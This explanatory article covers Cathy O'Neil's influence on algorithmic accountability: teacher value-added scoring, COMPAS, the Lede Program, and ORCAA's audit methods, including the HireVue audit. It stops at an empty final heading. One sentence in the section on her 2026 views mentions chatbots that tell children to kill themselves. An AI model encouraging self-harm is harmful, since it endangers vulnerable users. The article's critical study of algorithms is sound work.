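# Cathy O'Neil's influence on algorithmic accountability and auditing

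## Who is Cathy O'Neil, and what is a "weapon of math destruction"?

Cathy O'Neil is an American mathematician and data scientist, best known for *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a 2016 book about scoring systems that harm the people they score. Schools, courts, lenders and employers use such systems to help decide who keeps a job, who gets a loan and how long a prisoner serves. The book made the longlist for the National Book Award and won the Euler Book Prize of the Mathematical Association of America in 2019. Its subject is now called algorithmic accountability, the duty of those who build or use an algorithm to explain it, answer for its effects and correct them. In this debate, an algorithm is any fixed procedure that scores people or decides about them, from a points questionnaire to a language model.

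### From number theory to Occupy Wall Street

O'Neil earned a doctorate in mathematics at Harvard, was a postdoc at MIT and became a professor at Barnard College, where, according to O'Reilly's *About the Author*, she published on arithmetic algebraic geometry. In 2007, a little over a year before the markets collapsed, she left for D. E. Shaw, a hedge fund that trades on mathematical models.

The crash gave her an example she has used ever since. Banks had bundled thousands of home loans into securities, and the rating agencies (Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch) graded the bundles. Investors could not see the individual loans, so they trusted the grades, and AAA meant almost no risk. The agencies earned their fees from the companies whose products they graded. Their risk models also treated defaults as largely unrelated. If 100 loans each have a 5 percent chance of default and the defaults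 are independent, the chance that more than 20 default is below one in ten million. But if a housing slump raises every borrower's risk to 25 percent at the same time, more than 20 will probably default.

In SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, a July 2026 podcast interview, O'Neil called the AAA ratings "mathematical lies". She objects to the model rather than the loan, and her book states that subprime mortgages were not weapons of math destruction, although Scientific American's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a 2016 review, gives them as a perfect example. A Columbia colleague, in a blog review also titled *Weapons of Math Destruction*, more bluntly called the modeling an accessory to fraud.

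She left the fund in 2009 for RiskMetrics, which sold risk estimates to banks and hedge funds. (The book's introduction gives 2011, which does not fit the rest of its chronology.) She found that the hedge funds bought the estimates mostly to look good to investors and that the big banks showed little interest in them. In 2011 she moved to an advertising start-up, where she built a model to predict which visitors to travel sites such as Expedia would buy something. That year she also joined Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against economic inequality, and ran its Alternative Banking Group at Columbia University. She said in 2026 that her colleagues in the group taught her to think about power and about who usually suffers from bias, and she began to ask the same questions about her day job. She later directed Columbia's Lede Program in data journalism and founded the audit firm ORCAA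 in 2016.

### Three criteria and a teacher's score

The book defines a weapon of math destruction by three features. It is opaque, meaning that the people it scores cannot see how their data turn into a score and may not know they are being scored. It has scale, which means it reaches large numbers of people or could easily grow to. And it harms many of them. O'Neil treats these features more as a general description than as strict requirements. She counts the *U.S. News* college ranking while admitting that it is less opaque than most, and she counts some small systems because they might spread.

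Washington, D.C. supplies the opening case. In 2009 the city's schools chancellor, Michelle Rhee, introduced an evaluation called IMPACT in order to find and dismiss weak teachers. For some teachers, half of it was a "value-added" score, which the consultancy Mathematica Policy Research calculated from students' test results. The premise, as *Value-Added Measures in Education* (2015) sketches it, is that every teacher adds or subtracts some expected amount to the test scores of all her students, so that suitable averaging will reveal the good ones. In the version O'Neil describes, the modelers predict a score for each student, and the teacher gets the average gap between result and prediction:

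$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{actual}_i - \text{predicted}_i)$$

That gap reflects the teaching, but also everything else the prediction misses, such as trouble at home, a lucky guess or a mistake in last year's scores. If the accidental part of one student's gap has a typical size of σ, the accidental part of the average for a class of n students is about σ/√n. For a class of 25 that is a fifth of σ, while for 10,000 students it would be a hundredth. This is why O'Neil objects that 25 or 30 students are far too few to judge a teacher by. Averaging also doesn't reduce the effect of an accident that hits the whole class at once.

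Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, believed she had encountered a weapon of math destruction. Her principal and her students' parents thought highly of her, and one evaluation described her as "one of the best teachers I've ever come into contact with". In 2011 the district fired her because of her low value-added score, as O'Neil recounts in *The Math Whizzes Who Nearly Brought Down Wall Street* (2017), a condensed excerpt from her book in The Saturday Evening Post. Many of Wysocki's students had come from a school where 29 percent had tested as advanced readers, five times the district average, but many struggled with simple sentences. Newspapers later found suspicious numbers of erasures on the tests at 41 schools, including that one. If someone had inflated the students' earlier scores, honest results a year later would have looked like a decline. A district official, Jason Kamras,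 called the erasures "suggestive" but the evidence inconclusive, and the dismissal stood.

The scoring was opaque to teachers. When Sarah Bax, a math teacher, pressed Kamras for months to explain the scores, he told her to wait for a technical report. Teacher scoring reached a large scale through policy. The Obama administration offered relief from federal penalties to districts that could demonstrate their teachers' effectiveness, and New York scored its teachers in a similar way. The scoring also did damage. The district dismissed 206 teachers that year, and Wysocki's poor school lost a good teacher to an affluent district in Virginia, which hired her within days.

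In New York, a teacher's score could change sharply from one year to the next. Tim Clifford, a middle-school English teacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. O'Neil also cites Gary Rubinstein, an educator and blogger, who found that among teachers who taught the same subject two years running, one in four moved by 40 points. She concludes that the scores are practically random, which is a slight overstatement. If both years' ranks were random, 36 percent of teachers would move by 40 points or more (0.6 × 0.6). One in four therefore suggests that the scores are very noisy but not entirely random, and they are still a poor basis for firing anyone.

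Clifford's own account is more complicated than the book's. In *Charting the Stages of Teacher Data Report Grief*, Clifford (2012) reported another score, a 56 for a class he taught jointly, and wrote that he had taught the same types of students in both years, but in the book he partly attributes the swing to a different mix of students. He also cited the education department's own margins of error, 35 percent for math and 53 percent for English, so officials knew the size of the problem.

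### Why nobody noticed

Errors like these could persist because no feedback exposed them. O'Neil writes that if Amazon recommended lawn-care books to teenage girls, clicks would plummet and its programmers would adjust the formula. But a school district that fires a teacher never sees how her next class would have done, and the dismissals are then taken as proof that the system works.

O'Neil uses baseball as a contrasting example of healthy modeling. Its statistics are public, and they record hits, balls and strikes directly, whereas schools have to use a proxy for good teaching. There are about a dozen games a day from April to October, so forecasters can soon see their mistakes, such as misjudging a hitter.

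Mathematica published a reply by one of the people who had built Washington's model, and some of its criticisms are right. Value-added scores made up 50 percent of the evaluation, later 35 percent, and only about a fifth of teachers had one. So the district probably dismissed many of the 206 teachers on other grounds, and O'Neil's account of one scoring system identifying 206 failures is too simple. The book is also wrong to call the model a guarded corporate secret, since the reply cites five public technical reports and free program code very similar to Washington's. But a technical report is little help to a teacher who wants to know why she in particular failed. The model's builder also argues that classroom observations supplied the missing feedback, because district leaders would notice if the two measures kept conflicting. But Wysocki lost her job even though her score conflicted with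 her supervisors' praise.

On O'Neil's book tour, the point people raised most often was that value-added was only one of several measures, as the education historian Ravitch (2016) relayed. Statistically, though, one measure can still dominate the total. Suppose that observers' marks have a standard deviation of 5 points, value-added scores have one of 20, and the two are uncorrelated. At equal weights, value-added scores produce 94 percent of the variance in the total. At a weight of 35 percent, they still produce 82 percent. When observers give nearly everyone similar marks, the noisy value-added score determines who comes last.

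There was some checking. Ujifusa (2014), in *Teaching Profession News in Brief*, reported that the district had disclosed errors in the scores of 44 of the 440 teachers evaluated this way in 2012–13. Half of the 44 had been rated too low and half too high, and one had been fired because of the error. But these were calculation mistakes, separate from the noise in the method, and the district disclosed them after the firing.

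### What the book proposed

O'Neil begins with the modelers, who she says should swear an oath as doctors do. She borrows one that two financial engineers, Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott, wrote after the 2008 crash. She does not expect much from it, because an oath restrains only scrupulous people and bosses press modelers for particular answers.

Her larger proposal is the algorithmic audit, a structured examination of whether an algorithm harms or mistreats people in a particular use. The auditor would first treat the system as a black box, collect its outputs (this defendant is a medium risk, that teacher falls in the lowest tenth), infer the assumptions behind them and score those assumptions for fairness. For sentencing tools, she suggests comparing judges' decisions before and after they started using the tool. If the tool penalizes poverty, she thinks its owners should remove inputs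 such as a defendant's acquaintances, job and credit rating, even if that makes the tool less accurate. She would not try to repair some systems, including value-added scoring.

O'Neil wants lawmakers to give people the right to know when someone is using a credit score to judge them, and to correct the data behind it. She wants the same rules for the newer scores that online lenders compile. She argues that disability law should cover personality tests and health scores at work, and that medical privacy law should cover the health data that employers and apps collect. She also looks with some envy at European limits on reusing personal data. She wants web companies to open their platforms to outside auditors; Google at the time barred researchers from creating the fake profiles they needed to test its search engine.

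InfoQ's *Book Review* criticized all this as weaker than the diagnosis and called for at least a proof of concept of an audit. The criticism is fair, because the book gives an auditor a starting point but doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use or how large a gap is too large.

### The 2026 version, and the comparison with people

By July 2026, O'Neil was describing the danger differently. She told SuperDataScience that an algorithm is terrifying because of its secrecy, its unaccountability (nobody in particular has the job of checking whether it is right or answering for mistakes) and people's lack of choice about using it. Secrecy corresponds to opacity in her earlier definition, but scale and damage are no longer on the list. The new list is more practical because proving damage takes data, usually held by the system's owner, whereas anyone can ask from the start who answers for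 errors and whether a person can refuse.

O'Neil insists that complexity has nothing to do with whether an algorithm is a weapon of math destruction. The algorithms she finds most frightening estimate whether a convict will be arrested again, and some of them are questionnaires whose points somebody adds up. Value-added scoring, which is essentially an average, also supports her view. Complexity does matter to secrecy, though, because a court can publish a points table and a defense lawyer can redo the sum, which is hardly possible with a language model. More recently, she has ranked chatbots that tell children to kill themselves among the worst algorithms, but they fit her own criteria poorly because no child is obliged to use one.

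Principals, loan officers and judges make bad decisions too, and the book seldom compares an algorithm's errors with theirs. O'Neil concedes in passing, for instance, that sentencing tools make sentences more consistent and that loan officers used to shut out entire races. Her answer in 2016 was that people change as society changes, while a model keeps repeating the past until an engineer changes it. That may be true in the long run, but it doesn't show whether people or models make more errors today. Her damage criterion also doesn't involve weighing harms against benefits, since the point, she writes, is that many people suffer, whether or not others benefit.

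In the 2026 interview, the host relayed a question from a vice president at Deutsche Bank, who asked whether we are holding AI to a higher standard than humans. O'Neil called it a fair question and said she was "all for doing both". She said an organization that wants to replace people with an algorithm should first run the two in parallel, which forces it to decide what working well means. She said the officials behind the teacher scores skipped this step partly because they could not agree on the best way to judge a teacher.

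This rule is hard to fault for new systems, but it doesn't settle the old cases. A parallel run might have shown that the algorithm was the better of the two, and the book has no such run to report. Mathematica's builder cites studies in which teaching in Washington kept improving. Those studies include teachers who had no value-added score, so they are evidence about the city's schools as a whole and only weak evidence about the algorithm.

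### What was already there in 2016

Several people had covered much of this before O'Neil. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Christian Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs for testing online platforms. They adapted an older method in which researchers have matched applicants of different races apply for the same apartment or job. Their designs range from reading the code to running fake user accounts and recruiting volunteers who pool what they see. O'Neil's book covers a wider range of settings but adds no new method. Many of her cases are in schools, courts and workplaces, where a researcher cannot simply open an account. Data Skeptic, a data science podcast, wished she had acknowledged such work, and gave Sandvig's as an example. She does briefly mention similar projects at Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and MIT.

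Nicholas Diakopoulos, in *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2014), had shown journalists how to investigate a hidden system by comparing its inputs with its outputs. O'Neil's book adds stories about named people whose scores no one will explain, along with a statistical reason to suspect that the mistakes will persist. The most similar book is *The Black Box Society* (2015), in which the law professor Frank Pasquale described how secrecy shields credit scoring, search engines and finance, and called for regulation. O'Neil shares his subject and much of his program, and adds a former insider's account of how such models go wrong.

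Dorling (2016), reviewing *Weapons of Math Destruction* for Times Higher Education, called the book very valuable. He also said that everything it refers to was already public, that it contains no equations, and that it offers little evidence for some claims, such as those about political microtargeting. His assessment seems about right. O'Neil's contribution in 2016 was a name and an explanation that a general reader could follow.

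Because so much was already in place, timing alone is almost no evidence that O'Neil influenced a later law or investigation. The best evidence is her own participation, where she did the analysis, taught the course or ran the audit. It is weaker but still solid evidence when a researcher, reporter or lawmaker names her or her book as a source. For example, O'Neil herself made the book's case against Washington's teacher scores, and Mathematica's reply names the book, so her argument reached the people who built the model. But the score's weight had already been cut from 50 percent to 35 when she published, so she can take no credit for that change.

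## How did she change journalism and research about algorithms?

O'Neil's most direct work in journalism was the Lede Program, a summer course in data and programming at Columbia Journalism School. The idea was largely Mark Hansen's, but O'Neil became the program's first director in 2014, recruited its teachers and taught one of its classes.

### A course for people who could not program

Hansen, a statistician, ran Columbia's Brown Institute for Media Innovation. The university had offered a joint degree in journalism and computer science since 2010, but it struggled to find journalists who were ready for the computing. In August 2013, Nieman Lab's *Columbia is launching a new post-bac program to breed journalism unicorns* described a course meant to prepare them, like the ones college graduates take before applying to medical school. Its working title was Year Zero, and Columbia was still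 looking for a director.

O'Neil had some part in the thinking behind the program. In an essay for MediaShift, she recalled talking with Hansen that spring, when he was teaching journalists who knew little about data and she was working with engineers who didn't see how much storytelling matters in solving a problem. A year later, he needed someone to put their ideas into practice. She took the job in early 2014, when the program still had no name and classes were due to begin on May 27.

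O'Neil had planned six classes for the Lede Program. But she told a reader in the comments on *The Lede Program has awesome faculty* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, that a pilot of about 15 students could support only four, so she postponed visualization and networks. The program drew 17 students. Each class ran for seven weeks, with two three-hour meetings a week. The summer version, Lede-12, could stand alone, while Lede-24 added a fall semester in Columbia's computer science department or its data science institute. In *The Lede Program* (2014), Fordham Career Services advertised both versions to social scientists, designers and policy analysts, and promised that students needed no experience with data. Another of O'Neil's readers put the price at $13,000 for one semester.

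In the first half of the summer, students learned to write Python, build databases and collect data from websites, including those with no convenient way to download it. The second half covered algorithms and, as O'Neil wrote in mathbabe's *The Future of Data Journalism, I hope* (2014), "how deeply to distrust algorithms".

O'Neil taught this distrust in a class called the Platform. She credited Hansen with inventing the class and quoted his description, which starts from the premise that computing tools are "never neutral" and carry the biases of their designers. An ordinary data class teaches students to run a model, but in the Platform they were also meant to ask who had built it, what the builders stood to gain and what they had left out. Her many guest lecturers included Emanuel Derman, who co-wrote the modelers' oath that she later borrowed for her book. She did not want her students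 to give up mathematical modeling altogether, and she noted that criticizing a model is easier than creating one.

She held the students to the same standard. They handed in their projects as iPython notebooks, which keep the code, results and explanation together so that anyone can rerun the analysis and change its assumptions. Her example was a notebook by Brian Keegan, a social scientist, who had reproduced an article about women in film from the news site FiveThirtyEight. She also liked a video on companies whose workers rely on food stamps, but complained that its makers had not shown their calculations. Showing calculations was probably the most useful habit the course taught, because reporters who want to expose secret scoring systems should not keep their own methods secret.

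### What became of it

Jonathan Soma, the main instructor for two of the four original classes, now directs the program. In 2024 the Stavros Niarchos Foundation gave it $200,000, which paid for six journalists from Greece to attend. Columbia still offered the course in 2025, as a ten-week summer intensive.

The Lede Program's emphasis seems to have moved toward practical skills. Penplusbytes' *Columbia Journalism School Lede Program* (2015) described a foundation in coding, statistics, data, algorithms and visualization. Nearly the same sentence appears in Columbia Journalism School's *Columbia Journalism Lede Program Partners with Stavros Niarchos Foundation* (2024), but without statistics and algorithms. The Columbia Journalism School (2025) listing names Python, SQL and data visualization and has no platform class. Advertisements don't include everything a program teaches, though, and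 Soma may well teach some of the old skepticism. According to Knight Foundation's *Jonathan Soma*, he has built tools for reverse-engineering recommendation systems.

The closest thing to the Platform at Columbia today is the Algorithms class in a separate master's program that Soma also directs. Students in the class learn to evaluate the models used by the institutions they report on, according to Columbia Journalism School's *M.S. in Data Journalism*. One graduate of the program, Kunle Falayi, showed how a small Virginia town had produced almost 7 million hits on the Flock network of surveillance cameras. Another, Hazel Gandhi, reported on weaknesses in the crowd-written fact checks that X and Meta rely on.

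Neither of them is credited with attending the Lede Program. Few of its graduates are easy to trace, and none seems to have become known for investigating algorithms. Ted Alcorn, who attended in 2024, was nominated for an explanatory journalism award, but that is a different kind of work. Reporters may leave a summer certificate out of their public biographies. Still, there is no good evidence that the course produced a generation of algorithm reporters, and its first class of 17 students made that unlikely.

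### ProPublica and the COMPAS score

The best-known investigation of an algorithm came from people O'Neil knew. In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published "Machine Bias", by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues. It examined COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The reporters compared the scores of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years.

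COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants who faced no new charge as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. It had rated 28 percent of Black defendants who did face a new charge as low risk, compared with 48 percent of white defendants. The team was named a Pulitzer Prize finalist for the series, according to The Markup's *Lauren Kirchner*.

O'Neil later oversimplified when she wrote that sentencing algorithms fail twice as often for Black defendants, a claim that Ethical Systems' *Cathy O'Neil to the Ivory Tower* repeated. Overall, COMPAS was wrong about roughly 36 percent of Black defendants and 33 percent of white ones. But it wrongly rated Black defendants high risk far more often, and wrongly rated white defendants low risk more often.

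Larson taught a session of the Lede Program on August 21, 2014, but since he was the teacher, the session doesn't show that the program influenced "Machine Bias". O'Neil wrote in mathbabe's *Jeff Larson kills it at the Lede Program* (2014) that he showed the class how ProPublica had gathered messages from the Obama campaign and worked backward to the rules that decided who got which one. The students discussed decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions, and learned how Larson had used clustering to pick out interesting emails in foreign languages. He then took them downtown to see the newsroom.

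Angwin had an even longer record. O'Neil, who had met her on an earlier visit to ProPublica, noted on mathbabe that in 2012, while at the Wall Street Journal, Angwin had used paid online volunteers to test why a search engine was inserting results about Obama but not about Romney. Both reporters were already investigating algorithms before O'Neil began teaching, and their COMPAS story came out some months before O'Neil's book. The three belonged to the same New York circle and probably encouraged one another, but any methods that spread through the Lede Program were ProPublica's.

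### What researchers cite the book for

INFORMS's *Weapons of mass instruction* (2017) reported that O'Neil's book had "created quite a stir in the analytics community". Academic researchers cite it too, but mostly as a statement of the problem.

Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened about 500 articles and reviewed 62 audits of algorithms in public use. He cites O'Neil for her examples of systems in hiring, lending and work scheduling that harm some groups more than others, then sets her book aside because auditing was not its primary topic. That remark is weak evidence of her influence either way, since the same sentence also sets aside Christian Sandvig's *Auditing Algorithms*, which is almost entirely about auditing. Bandy's search method is more informative. He looked for articles that cite any of three influential papers, Sandvig's and two others on the social power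 of algorithms, which he had often seen cited as motivation. O'Neil's book is not on the list, but he was choosing among papers and may not have considered a popular book. He also sorted the audits by method, using Sandvig's categories.

Bandy counted 25 audits of search engines, 12 of advertising systems and 8 of recommendation systems. Schools, courts and employers, which supply many of O'Neil's cases, got less attention, even though his definition of a public system explicitly included education and criminal justice. This is probably because researchers mostly audited the systems they could access.

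In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) trace the matched-applicant tests behind Sandvig's designs to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to measure racial discrimination that was still legal. In the 1970s the federal housing department paid for large-scale housing tests, and later researchers replaced live applicants with invented resumes. In the social sciences, an audit still means an experiment of this kind, but Vecchione and colleagues note that with algorithms the word has come to cover almost any empirical study. ProPublica's work on COMPAS is an audit only in this looser sense, because the reporters compared existing records and varied nothing themselves. O'Neil also uses the word loosely, which is a problem because a company can announce an "audit" without telling the public what was tested.

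### The quarrel of November 2017

In a New York Times essay on November 14, 2017, O'Neil accused universities of neglecting the algorithms that make decisions about people. She wrote that there was "essentially no distinct field of academic study" devoted to understanding and criticizing them. She argued that professors are freer to criticize than technologists employed by companies, but that no department would give up a tenured post for such work when departments already fight over resources. She also acknowledged that academics often cannot get the data.

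People who had spent their careers on this were annoyed, and many said so within days. Ed Hackett, who edited the journal *Science, Technology & Human Values*, commented under mathbabe's *Op Ed in the NY Times* (2017), the post announcing the essay, that she should have done "a bit of research first". His journal had covered such questions for 45 years and had published a special issue on algorithms. Other commenters pointed to research on human-computer interaction, a conference series on fairness in machine learning and a workshop on ethics in language processing. In *Contra Cathy O'Neil, The 'Ivory Tower' Does Not 'Ignore Tech'*, Chopra (2017) added philosophy of technology and the legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Danielle Citron. The education writer Stephen Downes reported that the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan had named nine universities with relevant programs.

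Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, worried that O'Neil's alarmist tone could lead to defeatism and needless hostility to science, according to Boise State University's *Awake on the Autobahn* (2018).

The most detailed reply came from the computer scientists Mynatt, Zorn and colleagues (2017), who objected in *CCC Responds to New York Times Article* to the charge that their field had been "asleep at the wheel". Their main example of progress was differential privacy, a mathematical method, already used by Apple and Google, for limiting what anyone can learn about one person from data about a group. This is an odd answer to O'Neil, because a system can protect everyone's privacy perfectly and still lead a school to fire the wrong teacher. They described research on fairness itself as being at an early stage.

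That early work nevertheless contained something her book lacked. Mynatt and colleagues explain two ways to define fairness between groups. Demographic parity requires that the same fraction of a protected group as of the general population get the good outcome, such as a loan. Equality of opportunity looks only at qualified people, and requires that the system reject them at the same rate:

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{qualified, protected group}) = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{qualified, general population})$$

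ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS closely fits the second definition. If "qualified" means having no new charge and "reject" means rating someone medium or high risk, COMPAS rejected 45 percent of qualified Black defendants and 23 percent of qualified white ones, so it doesn't meet the definition. Academics were supplying such measures when O'Neil said they were ignoring the problem.

Her critics were right that the field existed, contrary to what she had written. Her argument about its standing in universities was stronger. One commenter who defended the older scholarship also said that most computer scientists had ignored it until the public forced them to pay attention. Another agreed that the work needed more money and publicity.

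A reply in the same thread, evidently by O'Neil, conceded part of the point. She regretted "missing the opportunity to talk about the people working in this field" but said her main target was administrations that sideline them. As a result, she argued, the average engineering student never meets their ideas, and the academics who advise politicians and the press are far too favorable to technology companies. This charge is narrower and more plausible than the one she had printed. Three weeks later she gave a talk on algorithms at Tufts University. The abstract, in Tufts University's *Holding Algorithms Accountable* (2017), promised examples of past audits and "existing holes in the literature".

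## How does an O'Neil audit work, and what did the HireVue case show?

The method of O'Neil's audit firm, ORCAA, clarifies much of what her book left vague about audits. ORCAA starts by talking to people, whereas the auditor in the book starts with an algorithm's outputs. O'Neil told SuperDataScience that she really audits bureaucracies and how they treat one kind of person compared with another.

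O'Neil set out the method in *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), a statement for a US Senate forum. The Ethical Matrix identifies the possible harms, Explainable Fairness measures gaps between groups, and a "cockpit" monitors the system once it is in use.

### The Ethical Matrix

The Ethical Matrix is a grid with a row for each group an algorithm affects and a column for each concern. O'Neil adapted it from the bioethicist Ben Mepham, as she and her co-authors acknowledge in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024).

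The auditors first specify who uses the algorithm, on whom and for what decision. In *Auditing as Policy* (2023), a note for the OECD, O'Neil gives the example of a score that estimates a person's risk of diabetes. A doctor can use it to keep a patient well, while an employer can use it as a pretext for rejecting an applicant. An audit of the doctor's use would miss the harm the employer does with the same formula.

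The auditors then ask each group how the system could fail them. With a hiring algorithm, a qualified applicant might fear a rejection that nobody can explain. Finally, the auditors rank the concerns by how serious they are. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides for a California Assembly committee, uses colors on the grid to mark the major risks and lists tests and repairs for each of the worst ones.

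This is a good way to find problems that accuracy figures don't show, but it depends on whom the auditors invite, because a group nobody thinks of gets no row. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* suggested that the European Union could make including affected groups mandatory when public bodies use AI for consequential decisions. Nothing obliges a client who commissions an audit to include them.

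### Explainable Fairness, with a worked example

If the concern is unequal treatment, the auditors have to quantify it. ORCAA's slides *Explainable Fairness* (2022) start from the principle that no group should fare better than others on average without a valid explanation. The auditors choose a protected characteristic, such as race, and an outcome, such as the interest rate on a loan. They measure the gap between groups, adjust for legitimate factors that might explain it, and measure again. Lenders and insurers often don't record race, so the auditors may have to estimate it from names and addresses. *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel, 2024) sets out the framework in full.

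Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers in group A and 1,000 in group B. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Borrowers with high credit scores | Rate for high scores | Rate for low scores | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| Group B | 40% | 6.4% | 10.4% | 8.8% |

Group B pays 2 percentage points more on average, partly because more of its members have low credit scores and the lender charges everyone with a low score more. Among borrowers with similar scores, group B pays 0.4 points more. In her Senate statement, O'Neil gives a hypothetical standard for student loans, under which rates are fair if they differ by less than one point between races after accounting for FICO scores, a common US credit score. This lender would meet that standard, though its gap is twice the limit before accounting for credit scores.

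The verdict therefore depends on whether a credit score is a legitimate factor. A lender can argue that people with low scores default more often. But Black and Hispanic Americans often have lower scores, according to a report cited in the MIT Sloan article. If past discrimination helped cause that difference, some of the 1.6 points that the allowance removes may reflect the unfairness the auditors were looking for.

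ORCAA's slides propose a way to decide such disputes, using car insurance. The outcome they choose is the loss ratio, the share of a customer's premium that the insurer pays out in claims. The rest of the premium goes to expenses and profit:

$$LR = \frac{\text{losses}}{\text{premium}} = 1 - \frac{\text{expenses}}{\text{premium}} - \frac{\text{profit}}{\text{premium}}$$

If one group has more accidents and pays proportionately more, its loss ratio is the same as everyone else's. A gap in loss ratios must come from expenses, which an insurer might be able to justify, or from profit, which ORCAA thinks the insurer probably can't. Choosing this outcome means accepting higher expected claims as a fair reason to charge more, before any debate about credit scores.

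The first regression looks for a raw gap:

$$LR = c + \beta_1\,\text{Race} + \varepsilon$$

Race is 1 for white, Asian and Pacific Islander drivers and 0 for everyone else. β₁ is the gap between the two groups' average loss ratios, and ε is the variation between individuals that race doesn't explain. If there is a gap, and the insurer has successfully argued for two legitimate factors, the value of the car and the driver's credit score, the auditors run a second regression:

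$$LR = c + \beta_1\,\text{Race} + \beta_2\,\text{Value} + \beta_3\,\text{FICO} + \varepsilon$$

Now β₁ compares drivers with similar cars and credit scores. In the loan example, the same two steps would give a β₁ of 2 and then 0.4.

To count as legitimate, a factor generally has to predict the loss ratio well without being too close a stand-in for race. ORCAA divides the share of the variation in loss ratios that the factor explains by the share of the variation in the factor that race explains. If credit scores explained 6 percent of the variation in loss ratios, and race explained 3 percent of the variation in credit scores, the result would be 2. The slides give the passing mark only as "x", so it is unclear whether 2 is enough. In a comment on the slides, ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, wrote that insurers would probably insist on counting the value of the car, and that he thought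 ORCAA had to allow such factors "even if they are highly correlated with race". He added that ORCAA still needed to figure this out.

Under the test in the slides, an insurer also passes if β₁ is not statistically significant, which is too lenient. Most drivers make no claim in a given year and a few make very large ones, so individual loss ratios vary widely. If their standard deviation were 3, comparing 1,000 drivers with 1,000 others would give a standard error of about 0.13. The test would usually miss a real gap of 10 cents per dollar of premium, and a small insurer could pass because it has few customers.

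Explainable Fairness requires people to say which explanations they accept, which is an advantage over simply stating that an algorithm is unbiased. ORCAA designed it largely for regulators, who could apply the same test to a whole industry and tighten it over time. In the California slides, the step where the parties decide on an explanatory factor begins with the word "Negotiate". But in a commissioned audit, the only parties may be the auditor and the client, and the client benefits from every added factor.

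### The cockpit

A system that passes its audit can still go wrong later, when its users or the people it scores change, so it needs monitoring. O'Neil compares this monitoring to an airplane's cockpit, where each important risk has a dial with a redline. Her OECD note describes a hiring algorithm that gives applicants a "fit score" from 1 to 100 and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers. Managers then choose whom to interview from these tiers. To watch for bias against women, the employer could track men's and women's average scores, their shares of each tier and how many of them get interviews. These measures can give different results, since managers might interview fewer women even if average scores are equal.

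O'Neil wants several dials because people can game a single one. In finance she worked on value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example 5 percent of the time. Traders could lower that number by pushing their risk into the worst 5 percent of cases, which it doesn't measure.

O'Neil's favorite working example is the settlement of a Justice Department lawsuit against Meta over how its algorithms showed housing ads. The settlement requires Meta to compare, by race and sex, the people eligible to see an ad with the people who actually see it. The targets tighten over time, and an independent monitor checks the results. By contrast, a company that commissions a cockpit voluntarily can set its own redlines and ignore them.

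### The audit of HireVue

HireVue sells software that records job applicants answering set questions and can score them for employers. More than 700 companies, including Delta and Unilever, used it by January 2021, according to VentureBeat. In 2019 a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's AI assessments, and critics particularly disliked the analysis of applicants' faces. HireVue hired ORCAA, which did the audit in April and May 2020.

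ORCAA's eight-page *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's ready-made tests for people at the start of their careers, including college students. Algorithms scored applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving, based on their recorded answers and their performance in games. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA did not examine the custom tests that HireVue builds around a client's own data, such as sales figures.

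The auditors interviewed HireVue's data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff. Outside the company, they spoke to a client, an AI fairness researcher, two organizations representing minority applicants (Jopwell and re:work) and one representing neuro-atypical applicants (Integrate Advisors). Integrate Advisors had already reviewed interview questions for HireVue, so it was not a complete outsider. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, later said that ORCAA had also talked to job candidates, but the report lists only organizations that represent them.

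The people interviewed worried most about differences in scores between groups. HireVue's main check was the adverse impact ratio, the lowest group's pass rate divided by the highest group's. ORCAA gives the example of a test that 75 percent of men and 70 percent of women pass:

$$\frac{0.70}{0.75} = 0.93$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment regulators, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination, so this test passes easily. But the rule allows large gaps. If 75 percent of men pass, women's pass rate can be as low as 60 percent without breaking the rule. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 150 fewer women than men would pass.

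HireVue also checked whether gaps were statistically significant, and withheld a test only if the gap was both large and significant. When the evidence was partial, it advised clients not to use the test to reject people. It was already doing all this before the audit. The figure of 0.93 is only an illustration, and ORCAA published no pass rates for HireVue's real applicants.

The audit's most concrete finding concerned very short answers. HireVue's software sent about 5 percent of videos to a human scorer because they contained too little usable speech. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority applicants more often gave answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that it had enough short answers in its training data and then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap. But this only equalized how often a human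 reviewed the answers. If the algorithm gives short answers lower scores than a human would, the change may have hurt the applicants it was meant to help. ORCAA gave no figures on that.

HireVue also found suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely to abandon the test. An adverse impact ratio can miss this because pass rates may exclude people who don't finish. The company planned a survey on dropout and was studying whether accents affected scores.

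ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of which repairs it had made and of its data security, which ORCAA said was outside its expertise. ORCAA also vouched for its client's motives, which an auditor has no need to do, writing that a voluntary audit was evidence that HireVue "cares about issues of fairness and bias".

### The press release and the dispute

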